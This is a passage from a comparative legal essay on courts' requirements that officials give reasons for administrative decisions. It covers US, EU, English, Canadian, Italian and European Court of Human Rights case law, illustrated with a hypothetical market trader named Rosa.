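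*White Lion* concerned what the Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquid, who needed its permission to keep selling their products. The agency had published guidance on how to apply, and more than 500 companies sought approval for over 6.5 million products. It then rejected applications in bulk for lack of strong scientific evidence that the flavours did more good for adult smokers than harm to young people.

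The manufacturers said that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. The justices unanimously rejected three of their four points, including the one about what evidence was necessary. They accepted that applicants may have thought the standard was less demanding, but found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance. An agency that keeps its guidance vague therefore gives people less to hold it to, much as an officer does by refusing Rosa "in all the circumstances".

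The fourth point was harder to excuse, because the agency had called applicants' plans for keeping their products away from children "critical" and then did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency". The agency no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency had read very similar plans from other companies and refused them anyway.

The appeals court had held that a remand is necessary unless the law would have forced the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court thought that went too far, because a remand can also be pointless in other cases, such as when an agency relied on many findings and only one was unsound. The Court sent the case back without setting out a complete test. As The Regulatory Review noted, the justices also indicated that showing the agency would have decided the same way may not be enough to avoid a remand.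 So if an official ignored Rosa's six years of clean inspections but insists that considering them wouldn't have changed the decision, she can't be sure whether she is entitled to a new one.

### How much evidence, and how many answers?

Courts have been more forgiving when an agency had little data on a problem. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasters in the same market, predicting that the change was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. An appeals court found the supporting figures badly inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the Commission had asked for better evidence and received almost none, and because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require an agency to commission its own studies. Kavanaugh wrote that a decision need only be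 reasonable and reasonably explained.

He repeated that standard in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. The environmental report was more than 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court wanted more on the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to defer to agencies on how far such a report should go and how much detail it needs.

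The Court was much stricter in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a plan to reduce pollution blowing across state lines from 23 states. It chose the required equipment by weighing costs and benefits across all of them. Some commenters asked whether the same requirements would make sense if states dropped out. Courts then blocked the plan from applying to twelve of the states. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan during the litigation because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the agency had probably failed to answer the commenters adequately.

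This complaint resembles Rosa's, which was also about an unanswered argument. The agency later explained why it thought the number of states made no difference, but the majority treated that explanation as an after-the-fact reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought that the comments had barely raised the point and that the agency's method did not appear to depend on how many states took part.

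Her dissent is persuasive on the practical problem. An agency may receive thousands of comments, and it can't always tell which sentence a court will consider important. It is safest to answer everything at length, and many statements that are supposed to be concise now run to hundreds of pages. But the majority's rule protects people with sound objections, because without it an agency could wait to answer them until someone sued.

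### Arrests at immigration courts

The 23 June 2026 ruling in *Pablo Sequen v. Albarran* shows how the test works when an agency barely explains itself. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered new policies on arresting immigrants at courthouses and holding them afterwards.

In 2021 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) limited courthouse arrests to exceptional cases, such as threats to national security, reasoning that arrests might frighten people away from court. The office that runs the immigration courts adopted matching limits in 2023 and added that arrests could endanger bystanders, including children. Both agencies withdrew their limits in 2025. ICE described how courthouse arrests would help it enforce the law but didn't address its earlier concern about attendance. The courts' office criticized its own earlier grounds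 in terms such as "unpersuasive", "pretextual" or "unsubstantiated".

By an expert's count, weekly arrests at immigration courthouses in ICE's San Francisco area then rose from very few to nearly fifty, and a former immigration judge reported a dramatic fall in attendance at preliminary hearings. The government argued for over a year that ICE's new policy covered immigration courts, but in March 2026 ICE told its lawyers that the policy never had. ICE had also cancelled the old limits, which left its officers with no internal guidance on these arrests.

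Pitts vacated the policies in full. *Can the Administrative Procedure Act limit rapid executive policy change?* (Kaus, 2026) quotes his finding of "a complete lack of decisionmaking": ICE had neither acknowledged that it was changing position nor dealt with the main reason for its old one. A third policy had waived the usual twelve-hour limit on keeping people in short-term holding cells. According to a later update in *Pablo Sequen v. Kaiser* (Vamshidhar, Pollard and Abufarha, 2025), the ruling found that ICE had not considered alternatives to the waiver, which also conflicted with its other policies.

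This is an ordinary application of *Fox*, and it doesn't prevent ICE from readopting the same policies with a proper explanation. It is also a trial court's decision, and the case was still pending in July 2026. Kaus, a retired California judge, warns that such rulings have often not lasted. Earlier that June, a judge in Massachusetts ordered the government to restore historical exhibits it had removed from national parks, and an appeals court suspended her order.

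### Does the test slow agencies down or let judges make policy?

Some critics say that fear of losing in court makes agencies slow to issue rules, a problem they call ossification. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the car-safety agency responded to defeats in court by largely giving up on new rules and ordering recalls instead. This is a serious drawback because a rule can improve every new car, while a recall fixes a defect in one model. The agency's response may not be typical, since *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, found little sign of a serious or widespread slowdown in the regulations it studied from 1950 to 1990.

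There is better evidence for the charge that judges' policy views influence their rulings. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Sunstein and Thomas Miles studied appeals-court decisions about the environmental and labour agencies. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions, and Republican appointees were more likely to uphold conservative ones. If judges checked only whether the agency had given an explanation, their rulings should not show this pattern.

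Adrian Vermeule and Gersen, in *Thin rationality review*, want courts to ask for much less. Agencies have limited time, money and information, so an agency may sensibly choose a policy without comparing it with every alternative. Experts may also know things they can't easily explain to a judge who lacks their training. On this view, an agency must still have reasons, but one of them may be that it lacked the time or money to study the question further.

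Experts pose a difficulty for any duty to give reasons. A food inspector may correctly predict that Rosa's stall will become dirty but be unable to say exactly how she knows. Yet Rosa can't challenge knowledge that the inspector never states, and a reviewer can't distinguish it from prejudice. Reasons about time and cost are easier to accept because Rosa can dispute them. If the car-safety agency had written that an airbag rule would take too long to prepare, State Farm could have argued that it wouldn't.

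Vermeule and Gersen also say that the Supreme Court already practises thin review. By the time they wrote, the Court had ruled on 64 claims that an agency had acted arbitrarily, counting from the term in which it decided *State Farm*, and agencies had lost only five. They think *Baltimore Gas* (1983) represents the Court's approach better than *State Farm* does. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power stations, that buried waste would not leak.

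Their figure of 92% covers only the few disputes that the justices choose to hear, often because a lower court has ruled against the government. It doesn't measure how often agencies lose in other courts, or how many weak explanations officials improve because they expect a challenge. In *To the Chevron Station*, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) traced cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s and found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. The figure is old, but it suggests that a remand is often worth winning, even though most remands don't lead to major changes.

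### Is the test in the statute at all?

The current Supreme Court prefers to decide cases on the wording of statutes, which may threaten *State Farm*. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, the law professor Richard Pierce thinks the strong form of the test is hard to find in the Act. In 2008, as an appeals judge, Kavanaugh complained that courts were making agencies disclose the data behind their proposals although the Act's section on rulemaking did not require it. Pierce thinks Kavanaugh, now a justice, could use the same reasoning against *State Farm*. Pierce also points to a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a regulation because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. If "arbitrary" still had that meaning when Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Act requires very little of agencies.

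The history is less one-sided than this. Bolinder describes a 1936 case about telephone companies' accounts in which Justice Benjamin Cardozo examined each objection to see whether the regulators had exercised judgment or acted on a "whim". *Chenery* is an even greater problem for Pierce's reading, because the Court decided it three years before Congress passed the Act, and it bars an agency's lawyer from doing what the lawyer did in the 1935 case. Kavanaugh has since written the opinions in *Prometheus* and *Seven County*, which apply the test gently but do not question it.

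Bolinder concludes that *State Farm* fits the Act as long as judges apply it with great deference. His main concern is that they keep it separate from questions of law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. If Congress had told the park agency to license "suitable" traders, a judge would first decide, without deference, what limits "suitable" sets. The agency could choose within those limits, and the judge would ask only whether its choice was reasonable and reasonably explained. Bolinder fears that a court might skip the first step and approve an agency's view of its own powers merely because the agency explained it well.

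Pierce does not want the Court to use the textual argument he sets out. He thinks strict review has become more necessary as the political parties have moved apart and each new president tries to reverse the last one's policies. Government lawyers used to change their legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study counted as many as twenty changes in three years. He argues that people and businesses could plan with more confidence if presidents had to support major reversals with reasons and evidence.

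This is an argument about good government, and it would not persuade a judge who reads the Act differently. It is also limited by a gap in the law, because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, and no other statute imposes a general duty on presidents to explain themselves. By one count, 137 statutes let a president act directly. If the president personally closed the parks to food stalls under one of them, Rosa could still argue that the order exceeded the statute, but she could not use the Act to demand reasons.

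## What do EU, English and Canadian courts require of a statement of reasons?

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". This applies to a regulation that binds everyone in the EU's 27 countries as well as to a decision addressed to one company. EU regulations therefore open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain why the lawmakers acted. US law, by contrast, doesn't oblige Congress to explain a statute or, in general, the president to explain an order.

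The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons a right of the person affected. Under Article 41(2)(c), good administration includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Right to good administration*, 2016). Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies, so Rosa couldn't rely on it if she moved to Lille and the town refused her a market pitch.

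National officials who apply EU law may still have to give reasons, under principles the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has developed case by case. In *UNECTEF v Heylens* (1987), French officials had refused to recognise the Belgian diploma of Georges Heylens, Lille's football coach, without telling him why. The Court held that someone using the right to work in another member state must be able to learn the reasons for such a refusal, partly so that they can decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

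Under the Court's standard test, a statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can understand the measure and defend their rights, and judges can review it. How much detail it needs depends on the measure, its context and what the recipient already knows. A few recitals about the general situation and the lawmakers' aims are usually enough for a regulation, but a decision against one person needs more.

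### Missing reasons and wrong reasons

EU judges treat a failure to explain a decision as a different fault from a mistake in the decision. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), a case about French state aid, the Court of Justice criticised the lower court for not distinguishing the two. Missing or inadequate reasons breach an essential procedural requirement, and judges must raise the point even if no party does. But they can only consider whether the reasons are wrong, for instance because a fact is false, if the challenger makes that argument.

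The distinction also affects what the winner gets. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, charges banks a yearly contribution to a rescue fund. Seven French and German banks challenged their 2021 contributions before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and won. The Board then pointed out that the judges had found no flaw in the substance of its decisions, only that it had given insufficient reasons for the fund's annual target.

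The Court of Justice had earlier annulled the 2017 contribution of a German bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, because the Single Resolution Board had not given adequate reasons for it, as the Board acknowledged. Each bank's contribution depended partly on confidential data about its competitors. The judges did not make the Board disclose those data, but they expected it to supply enough aggregated, anonymous information for a bank to understand how its contribution was calculated. They also kept the contribution in force for up to six months while the Board wrote a new decision. A bank that wins only because the reasons were inadequate may therefore still have to pay the same amount once the Board has explained it properly.

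### A microscope in Munich

Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless someone in the European Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. German customs officers first let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110. In 1983 the European Commission supported them, saying that Philips made an equivalent instrument in the Netherlands.

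The university sued, and Germany's Federal Finance Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. The German judges were uneasy about how little review such decisions received, since the Court of Justice intervened in technical matters only if the Commission had made a manifest error or misused its powers. Judges without technical knowledge of microscopes will seldom be able to recognise a manifest error in a decision about them.

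In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice left the Commission its discretion over technical questions, but said that where an institution has such discretion, procedural rights are "of even more fundamental importance". The institution must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons.

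The Commission had done none of these. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the equipment, yet nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what it needed the microscope for, but had no chance to tell the experts. The Commission had copied its reasons from a decision it made in 1981, so the university couldn't tell whether the Commission had made a mistake about the microscope.

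The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding whether the Philips microscope was as good. A judge who can't compare two microscopes can still see that an expert lacks the right training or that an official has copied an old explanation. A standard like "suitable" creates a similar problem for anyone reviewing Rosa's refusal. A reviewer who can say little about the right answer has to concentrate more on how the officer reached the decision.

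The Court had been more lenient before. In an earlier dispute about a scientific instrument, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, described the Commission's reasons as "particularly compact" but thought them adequate. The opinion (available on lagen.nu) relied on a judgment about the University of Groningen, in which the Court had accepted similarly brief reasons. The Commission had addressed that decision to member states, which had attended the experts' meetings and knew the details. In the Munich case the judges asked what the university could understand, and the same test can be much stricter when judges have a less informed reader in mind.

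### Five allegations against Yassin Kadi

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets. Nobody told him the reasons or showed him the evidence, and in 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze because it breached his rights. The Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his comments and kept him on the EU list, though it had no evidence apart from the summary.

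Kadi sued again, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) summarises the second ruling. When someone challenges a listing, the EU authority has to establish that its reasons are well founded, rather than the listed person having to prove that they are unfounded. The judgment itself, published by the online law library BAILII, also requires the authority to state "individual, specific and concrete reasons", though not to answer each of the person's comments in detail.

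The judges then tested the allegations one at a time.

| Allegation | Detailed enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kadi helped found and run a charity that al-Qaeda absorbed in 2001 | Yes | No evidence of the link; Kadi produced documents to show that the charity had closed by 1998 |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to bin Laden | Yes | Perhaps enough for a listing in 2002, but too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 |
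| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | No evidence that the statement was accurate |
| People might have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares | Yes | No evidence of any such meetings |
| His firms in Albania passed money to extremists | No | No names of firms or extremists, and no dates |

Only the allegation about Albania failed as a statement of reasons. The General Court was wrong to dismiss the summary as generally too vague, because the other four allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer. He answered them, and the Commission had no evidence to support them. Likewise, if the council tells Rosa that another town revoked her licence in 2022 over food waste, it has given her an adequate reason even if the revocation never happened, and the detail makes the false claim easier for her to disprove.

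Other parts of the ruling favoured the authorities. A single allegation would have been enough to uphold the listing if it was detailed, proven and serious enough, even if the other four were defective. Judges may also consider evidence that the authority withholds from the person for security reasons, although they decide for themselves whether the secrecy is justified and how far it weakens the evidence. Kadi won his case nearly twelve years after the EU first froze his assets, and by then the UN committee had taken him off its list.

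### Explanations that arrive in court

On 29 January 2026, the Court of Justice took a strict approach to late reasons in a case about an employee of the Single Resolution Board whom the Court calls PB. In July 2021, the Board had left PB off its list of staff moving to a higher grade (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 28 November 2023 by PB against the judgment*, 2024). An internal committee had voted three to two against recommending him. The Board did not tell him how his merits compared with those of the colleagues who moved up, either in its decision or when it rejected his complaint.

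The Board supplied more reasons after PB sued. The General Court accepted them because PB could have inferred from the committee's opinion that his merits had fallen short. Union Syndicale's *Failure to state reasons* (2026), a newsletter from a trade union for EU staff, explains why the Court of Justice disagreed.

An institution that gave no reasons for a decision can't fix this by giving them in court. One that gave inadequate reasons may add to them there, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a recruitment competition with so many candidates that the institution could not practically explain each result in time. Even then, judges must check that the person had a real chance to respond to the new material. The General Court had checked neither point, and the Court of Justice annulled the Board's decision.

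The judges said that a decision containing some reasoning can still be treated as having no reasons, rather than inadequate ones, if the text is contradictory, unintelligible or so incomplete that the recipient can't follow it at all. An institution that writes something vague and hopes to improve it later therefore takes a considerable risk that its reasons will count as absent.

Oliver Mader, a lawyer who represents EU staff and wrote the newsletter's commentary, thinks the General Court's approach would have encouraged institutions to put off explaining their decisions until someone sued. He expects the ruling to apply wherever institutions have wide discretion. This seems likely, since the judges were mainly concerned that challengers shouldn't have to rebuild their case around reasons given halfway through it, and that concern isn't limited to staff disputes.

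### England's duty in some circumstances

English law has no equivalent of Article 296. Many statutes require reasons, as the 1982 Act does when a council proposes to refuse a street-trading licence. Where the statute is silent, the courts ask whether fairness requires reasons.

The modern English approach comes from *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993). Four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum time they must spend in prison as punishment. Judges recommended a period, but the Home Secretary could choose a longer one without telling the prisoner what the judges had recommended or why he disagreed. In the House of Lords, Lord Mustill said that English law recognised no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but he held that these prisoners were entitled to them. Few things could matter more to them than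 the length of the term, and without reasons they had almost no way to discover a mistake that a court could correct.

That argument would apply to a great many decisions, since anyone who receives no reasons will have trouble finding a mistake. English judges have limited it by considering what is at stake and the kind of decision. This approach is flexible, but officials and applicants may not know whether reasons were required until a judge rules.

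Once a duty to give reasons exists, the usual English test of whether they are adequate comes from *South Bucks v Porter (No 2)* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed a Romani woman in poor health to stay in her caravan on protected land, where she had lived for years without permission. The council complained that he hadn't properly explained how he had treated her unlawful occupation. The House of Lords upheld his decision. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate and must deal with the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error. The challenger must also show that the poor explanation caused them substantial prejudice, which EU judges don't generally require.

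*Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) shows how the duty to give reasons applies when councillors go against their own officers' advice. UK Human Rights Blog's *Reasons and planners again* (2017) describes a scheme that included 521 homes, a 90-apartment retirement village and a hotel on land west of Dover, part of it in an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. The developer also offered £5 million to repair Napoleonic fortifications. The council's planning officers advised against allowing the scheme as it stood, but councillors approved it without properly explaining why.

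Environmental regulations required the council to state its main reasons, and Daly's *Case Comment* (2017) records that it conceded it hadn't done so. The council argued that the Supreme Court should only declare the breach and let the permission stand, but the justices upheld the Court of Appeal's decision to quash it. According to HSF Kramer's *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018), they held that quashing is the only appropriate remedy when the defect goes to the heart of the justification. An explanation must leave no "genuine doubt" about what the council decided and why. The justices also rejected the idea that elected councillors deserve a gentler test. They applied Lord Brown's standard to local councils as well as to ministers and inspectors (Landmark Chambers, *Supreme Court on the duty to give reasons in planning cases*).

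Lord Carnwath also considered whether the common law would require reasons if the regulations did not. Local Government Lawyer's *Giving reasons for planning decisions* reports his view that there is still no general common-law duty to give them, but that the circumstances of a decision can create one. He thought this would typically happen when a council grants permission against its officers' advice, despite strong public opposition, for a project that departs from important policies. Because the council had already conceded a breach of the regulations, a strict reader could call these remarks obiter dicta. But the Court of Appeal had imposed such a duty earlier that year in a case about a football stadium, and Lord Carnwath approved its decision.

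Italian law reached a similar result by statute. *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy* (Delsignore and Ramajoli, 2021) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1990 requires an official who departs from the findings of the colleague who investigated the case to say why. This is sensible, because a reader can usually find councillors' reasons in their officers' report if they followed its advice, but not if they rejected it.

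### Canada starts from the reasons

Canadian law doesn't require reasons for every administrative decision either. But when a decision-maker has given reasons, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) requires courts to begin their review with those reasons.

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living there under false Canadian identities. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the Citizenship Act makes an exception for children of a diplomat or another "representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". After the FBI arrested his parents in the United States, Canada's Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his certificate, reasoning that spies are employees of a foreign government.

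Those few words can be read this way. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the Registrar hadn't dealt with the surrounding law. A neighbouring provision suggested that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, which undercover spies don't have. The Registrar also hadn't considered how many other children her reading might deprive of citizenship. The Court concluded that Vavilov was a citizen and didn't send the case back to the Registrar.

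The majority told reviewing judges to look for two kinds of serious flaw in the official's reasons, rather than work out their own answer first and measure the decision against it. One is illogical reasoning, such as a circular argument or a false dilemma. The other is a decision that is indefensible given the facts and law that limit the official's choice, including the statute, the evidence, the parties' arguments and past practice. The graver the consequences for someone, such as deportation, the more fully the reasons must explain why the decision is justified.

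The Supreme Court applied this method in *Mason v. Canada* (2023). Officials wanted to exclude two foreign nationals from Canada on security grounds. One, Earl Mason, had allegedly fired a gun after an argument in a bar, and the other had allegedly been violent towards intimate partners. Neither was accused of threatening national security. The Immigration Appeal Division decided that no link to national security was needed, because the relevant provision mentioned only violence that might endanger people in Canada.

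All the judges rejected that reading. Writing for the majority, Justice Mahmud Jamal criticised the Federal Court of Appeal for forming its own view of the provision and measuring the tribunal's decision against it, contrary to *Vavilov*. He began with the tribunal's reasons and found important gaps. The tribunal hadn't answered significant points that Mason had raised about the rest of the statute, or considered how widely its reading would apply. It had also ignored Canada's duty under the Refugee Convention not to return refugees to persecution. He held that these constraints overwhelmingly supported reading the provision to require a link to national security, so he saw no use in sending the question back to the tribunal.

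Justice Suzanne Côté agreed with the result but thought the courts should decide a legal question of this importance for themselves. The outcome gives her some support, because the majority also gave its own answer in the end. But because the majority started from the tribunal's reasons, Jamal could point to arguments the tribunal had left unanswered, and a future tribunal can learn from that even when interpreting a different provision.

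### How the four systems compare

EU, English and Canadian courts word their tests very similarly. They differ more in where they require detail and in how they treat a decision that is badly explained but may be right.

| System | How much detail? | Can the decider fill gaps later? | How far do judges examine the substance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brief grounds for refusing a request; much fuller reasons for a contested rule | It can elaborate on its original grounds after a remand, but new grounds need a new decision | They ask whether the choice was reasonable and fitted the evidence |
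| European Union | General aims for legislation; specific reasons for a measure against one person | Not if reasons were absent; exceptionally if they were inadequate | They look for manifest error in technical matters; they check the facts behind a sanctions listing |
| England | The main disputed issues, often briefly | It can clarify its reasons but not usually replace them | They look for legal error and irrationality |
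| Canada | More as the stakes rise; an answer to the central arguments | Judges can read reasons together with the file but can't invent better ones | They ask whether the reasoning and the result were reasonable |

A US agency has to defend a general rule in detail, as in *State Farm*, but owes a single applicant much less explanation. EU law does nearly the opposite, requiring only a few recitals for a regulation but specific reasons for a measure against one person. The EU approach does more for someone in Rosa's position, while the US approach does more for people affected by a general policy, who may have no other chance to object.

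Courts in all four systems distrust reasons that first appear in court. An English example is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), about a family who had moved from Greece to London and asked the council for housing. The council refused because it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed the family in Greece. After Mr Ermakov sued, a housing officer swore that he had accepted the harassment claim but thought the family should have stayed anyway. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on this, holding that an official may clarify reasons or correct a slip, but not replace them with different ones. A US court would probably have reached the same result under *Chenery*, and a Canadian court under *Vavilov*.

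The courts' scrutiny of a decision's substance is harder to compare, because Canadian judges don't separate the substance from the quality of the reasons. In Canada, poor reasons aren't a ground of challenge by themselves, so the challenger has to show that the flaw makes the decision itself unreasonable. EU judges officially assess the two separately, but they came close to mixing them in the Munich case when they asked for scientific reasons "capable of justifying" the Commission's conclusion.

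Suppose an official in each system ignored Rosa's argument that her daily waste-collection contract solved the rubbish problem. She would probably do best in Canada, where failing to deal with a central argument can make a decision unreasonable. In England she would have to show that the contract was one of the main issues in dispute and that the official's silence about it had really harmed her case. EU judges would expect the institution to have examined her argument carefully, but would not require a detailed answer. In the United States she could argue that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem, and the agency would reply that it owed her only a brief statement.

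### When formulaic reasons pass

Courts don't always enforce these standards strictly. Delsignore and Ramajoli, professors of administrative law in Milan, describe how the duty has steadily weakened in Italy. The country's Constitutional Court has called reasons the "very essence" of the legitimate use of administrative power, but the two professors find that Italian judges often excuse officials who give hardly any reasons.

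The statute lets an official refer to another document for the reasons, provided the decision identifies it and the person affected can obtain it. Delsignore and Ramajoli report that judges now accept reasons that a reader could piece together from documents the decision never mentions. Judges have also excused a complete lack of reasons where the law left the official no choice. For example, judges treat the reason for ordering the demolition of an illegal building as obvious from the building. For about twenty years, some judges have also let officials add reasons during the lawsuit.

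The two professors are especially critical of scores, which Italian judges accept as a sufficient statement of reasons in bar examinations and public tenders. The Constitutional Court approved this in 2011 because examiners have many candidates and little time. The professors doubt that writing a sentence or two would slow examiners down much.

They argue that the weakening is not confined to Italy and reflects a wider European wish to speed up administration. Their evidence consists of statutes and judgments, which show what judges will tolerate better than how often officials take advantage of it. Some EU rulings support their argument. In *Parliament v Innamorati* (1996), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's marks were an adequate statement of reasons for failing a recruitment competition. A year later, in *Germany v Parliament and Council*, Germany complained that a directive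 on bank-deposit guarantees did not explain why the EU had to act instead of the member states. The Court accepted recitals that addressed the question in general terms and never mentioned the treaty principle behind it.

The 2026 ruling for PB departs from two of the Italian practices. The Court of Justice refused to let the Board rely on what an employee could have guessed from a committee's opinion or finish its explanation in court. But it kept the exception for large competitions, where formulaic reasons are most common. The Canadian judges in *Vavilov* criticised formulaic reasons more directly, saying that reasons which repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a conclusion will rarely help a court understand a decision.

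Short reasons are arguably acceptable when an authority has to make thousands of similar decisions and applicants can easily check the results. An applicant who misses a deadline by a day doesn't need a long explanation. An essay mark is harder to check because it depends on the examiner's judgment. A candidate who fails can see by how much, but she can't tell from the mark whether the examiner misread her answer, overlooked a page or marked her down for something irrelevant.

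## Which decisions may go unexplained, and what is lost?

Other people besides examiners decide without explaining. Juries convict defendants without commenting on the evidence, and supreme courts turn away many appeals with a standard one-sentence response. In 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on one such response from the Netherlands.

A Moroccan man known as A.M. has a Dutch wife and Dutch children who live in the Netherlands. In 2019 the Dutch authorities refused him a residence permit because he already had one in Spain. He lost in a district court, which held that he had to prove that his children had no Spanish permit or couldn't get one. He appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, arguing that the district court had misread EU law and that the Court of Justice should settle the point.

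The Council of State thought the EU case law was already clear. It planned to reply that the appeal failed, that "there is no need to give further reasons", and that the appeal raised no question of wider legal importance. A Dutch statute allows this formula, but the judges first asked the Court of Justice whether EU law also allows it.

### Nine thousand short judgments

The Council of State's immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023. About 9,400 of them (85%), or 45 a week, had only summary reasoning.

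The judges defended the practice as part of a bargain. Parliament wanted to allow an appeal in every immigration case, and in return it let the judges concentrate on the appeals that raised important questions. Every applicant had already had a hearing and a fully reasoned judgment from a district court. The judges said that they always examined an appeal in full, even if nobody could tell this from the result. They also said that they received many requests to consult the Court of Justice, some with no argument.

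The judges themselves weakened this defence when they explained that a summary dismissal adopts the district court's result but not necessarily its reasoning, because they may have reached the same result on other grounds. A.M. could therefore read the district court's full reasons and still not know why he had lost his appeal.

A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must normally refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The 1982 judgment *Cilfit* allows three exceptions. The court need not refer a question if the answer can't affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct reading is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. In *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026), the Court of Justice held that a court relying on an exception must always state, "specifically and concretely", why it applies.

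The duty arises as soon as a party relies on EU law, even if nobody asks for a referral. It can also arise when no party mentions EU law, if the national court could or should have raised the point itself. The Court mainly wanted to keep EU law uniform across the member states, and the need for uniformity doesn't depend on how well a particular applicant argued.

### What *Remling* leaves alone

Dutch courts may still use the formula in many appeals. The Council of State did not ask whether brief dismissals were unlawful in general, so the ruling covers only cases that involve EU law. A court that rejects an appeal for breaking a procedural rule still does not have to explain why it made no referral.

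Even where the duty applies, the explanation can be short. A court may expressly adopt the lower court's reasons if those reasons dealt with the exceptions. A brief statement will usually do if the EU question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough if the Court of Justice has answered an identical question. A court that calls the answer obvious generally has to write more, including why it is convinced that judges elsewhere in the EU would find it equally obvious. This scale is sensible because readers can easily check a citation but not a judge's sense of what is obvious.

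*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* (2026) criticises the Court for not defining "specific and concrete". It predicts that refusals will be better explained but that referrals will not increase much, because the ruling gives nobody a right to one. A.M.'s case may well end in a better-explained refusal. His lawyer, Ellen Gelok, told Courthouse News that it was "a wonderful ruling" (*EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals*, 2026), but the case went back to the same Council of State, which considers his point settled and can dismiss his appeal again by citing the judgments that settle it. He would then know what to dispute, but could not appeal to a higher Dutch court.

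### A pension claim in Germany

He could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU and enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. The court has its own rule on unexplained refusals.

Heinz-Günter Gondert, a retired law firm partner born in 1949, got three years of pension payments from his firm, while partners born after April 1950 got five. He sued for the other two years, worth at least £552,000, claiming age discrimination. He won at first but lost on appeal. He then asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice for permission to appeal again, and drafted four questions for it to send to the EU court. The Federal Court refused, and said only that it had "also examined the question of an obligation to refer".

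In *Case of Gondert v. Germany* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that this refusal had made the proceedings unfair. The judges acknowledged the strain that heavy caseloads put on supreme courts, but said that a court must at least indicate which *Cilfit* exception it is relying on. The German government argued that Gondert's questions had been irrelevant, but the judges found nothing in the refusal to suggest that this had been the German court's reason.

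The Strasbourg minimum is very low. A court might need only a single clause to name which of the three exceptions it relied on, but Gondert would then have known whether to argue about relevance, past judgments or obviousness. The duty also protects only people who make a precise request. According to the Strasbourg court's guide, *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026), the applicant De Simone lost a similar complaint that month because he had challenged the German courts' reading of EU law only in broad terms.

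*Remling* is stricter on both points because the two courts protect different things. The right to a fair hearing belongs to the litigant, so it makes sense to ask what the litigant argued. Asking this also deals fairly with the Dutch judges' complaint about requests made without any argument.

Gondert had also complained that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused his case without giving reasons. The Strasbourg judges rejected that complaint. They allow the highest courts to cite only the relevant procedural provision when declining a case that raises no question of fundamental importance. Gondert received €3,000 in compensation and €2,000 for costs, but no pension money.

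### Four questions for a Belgian jury

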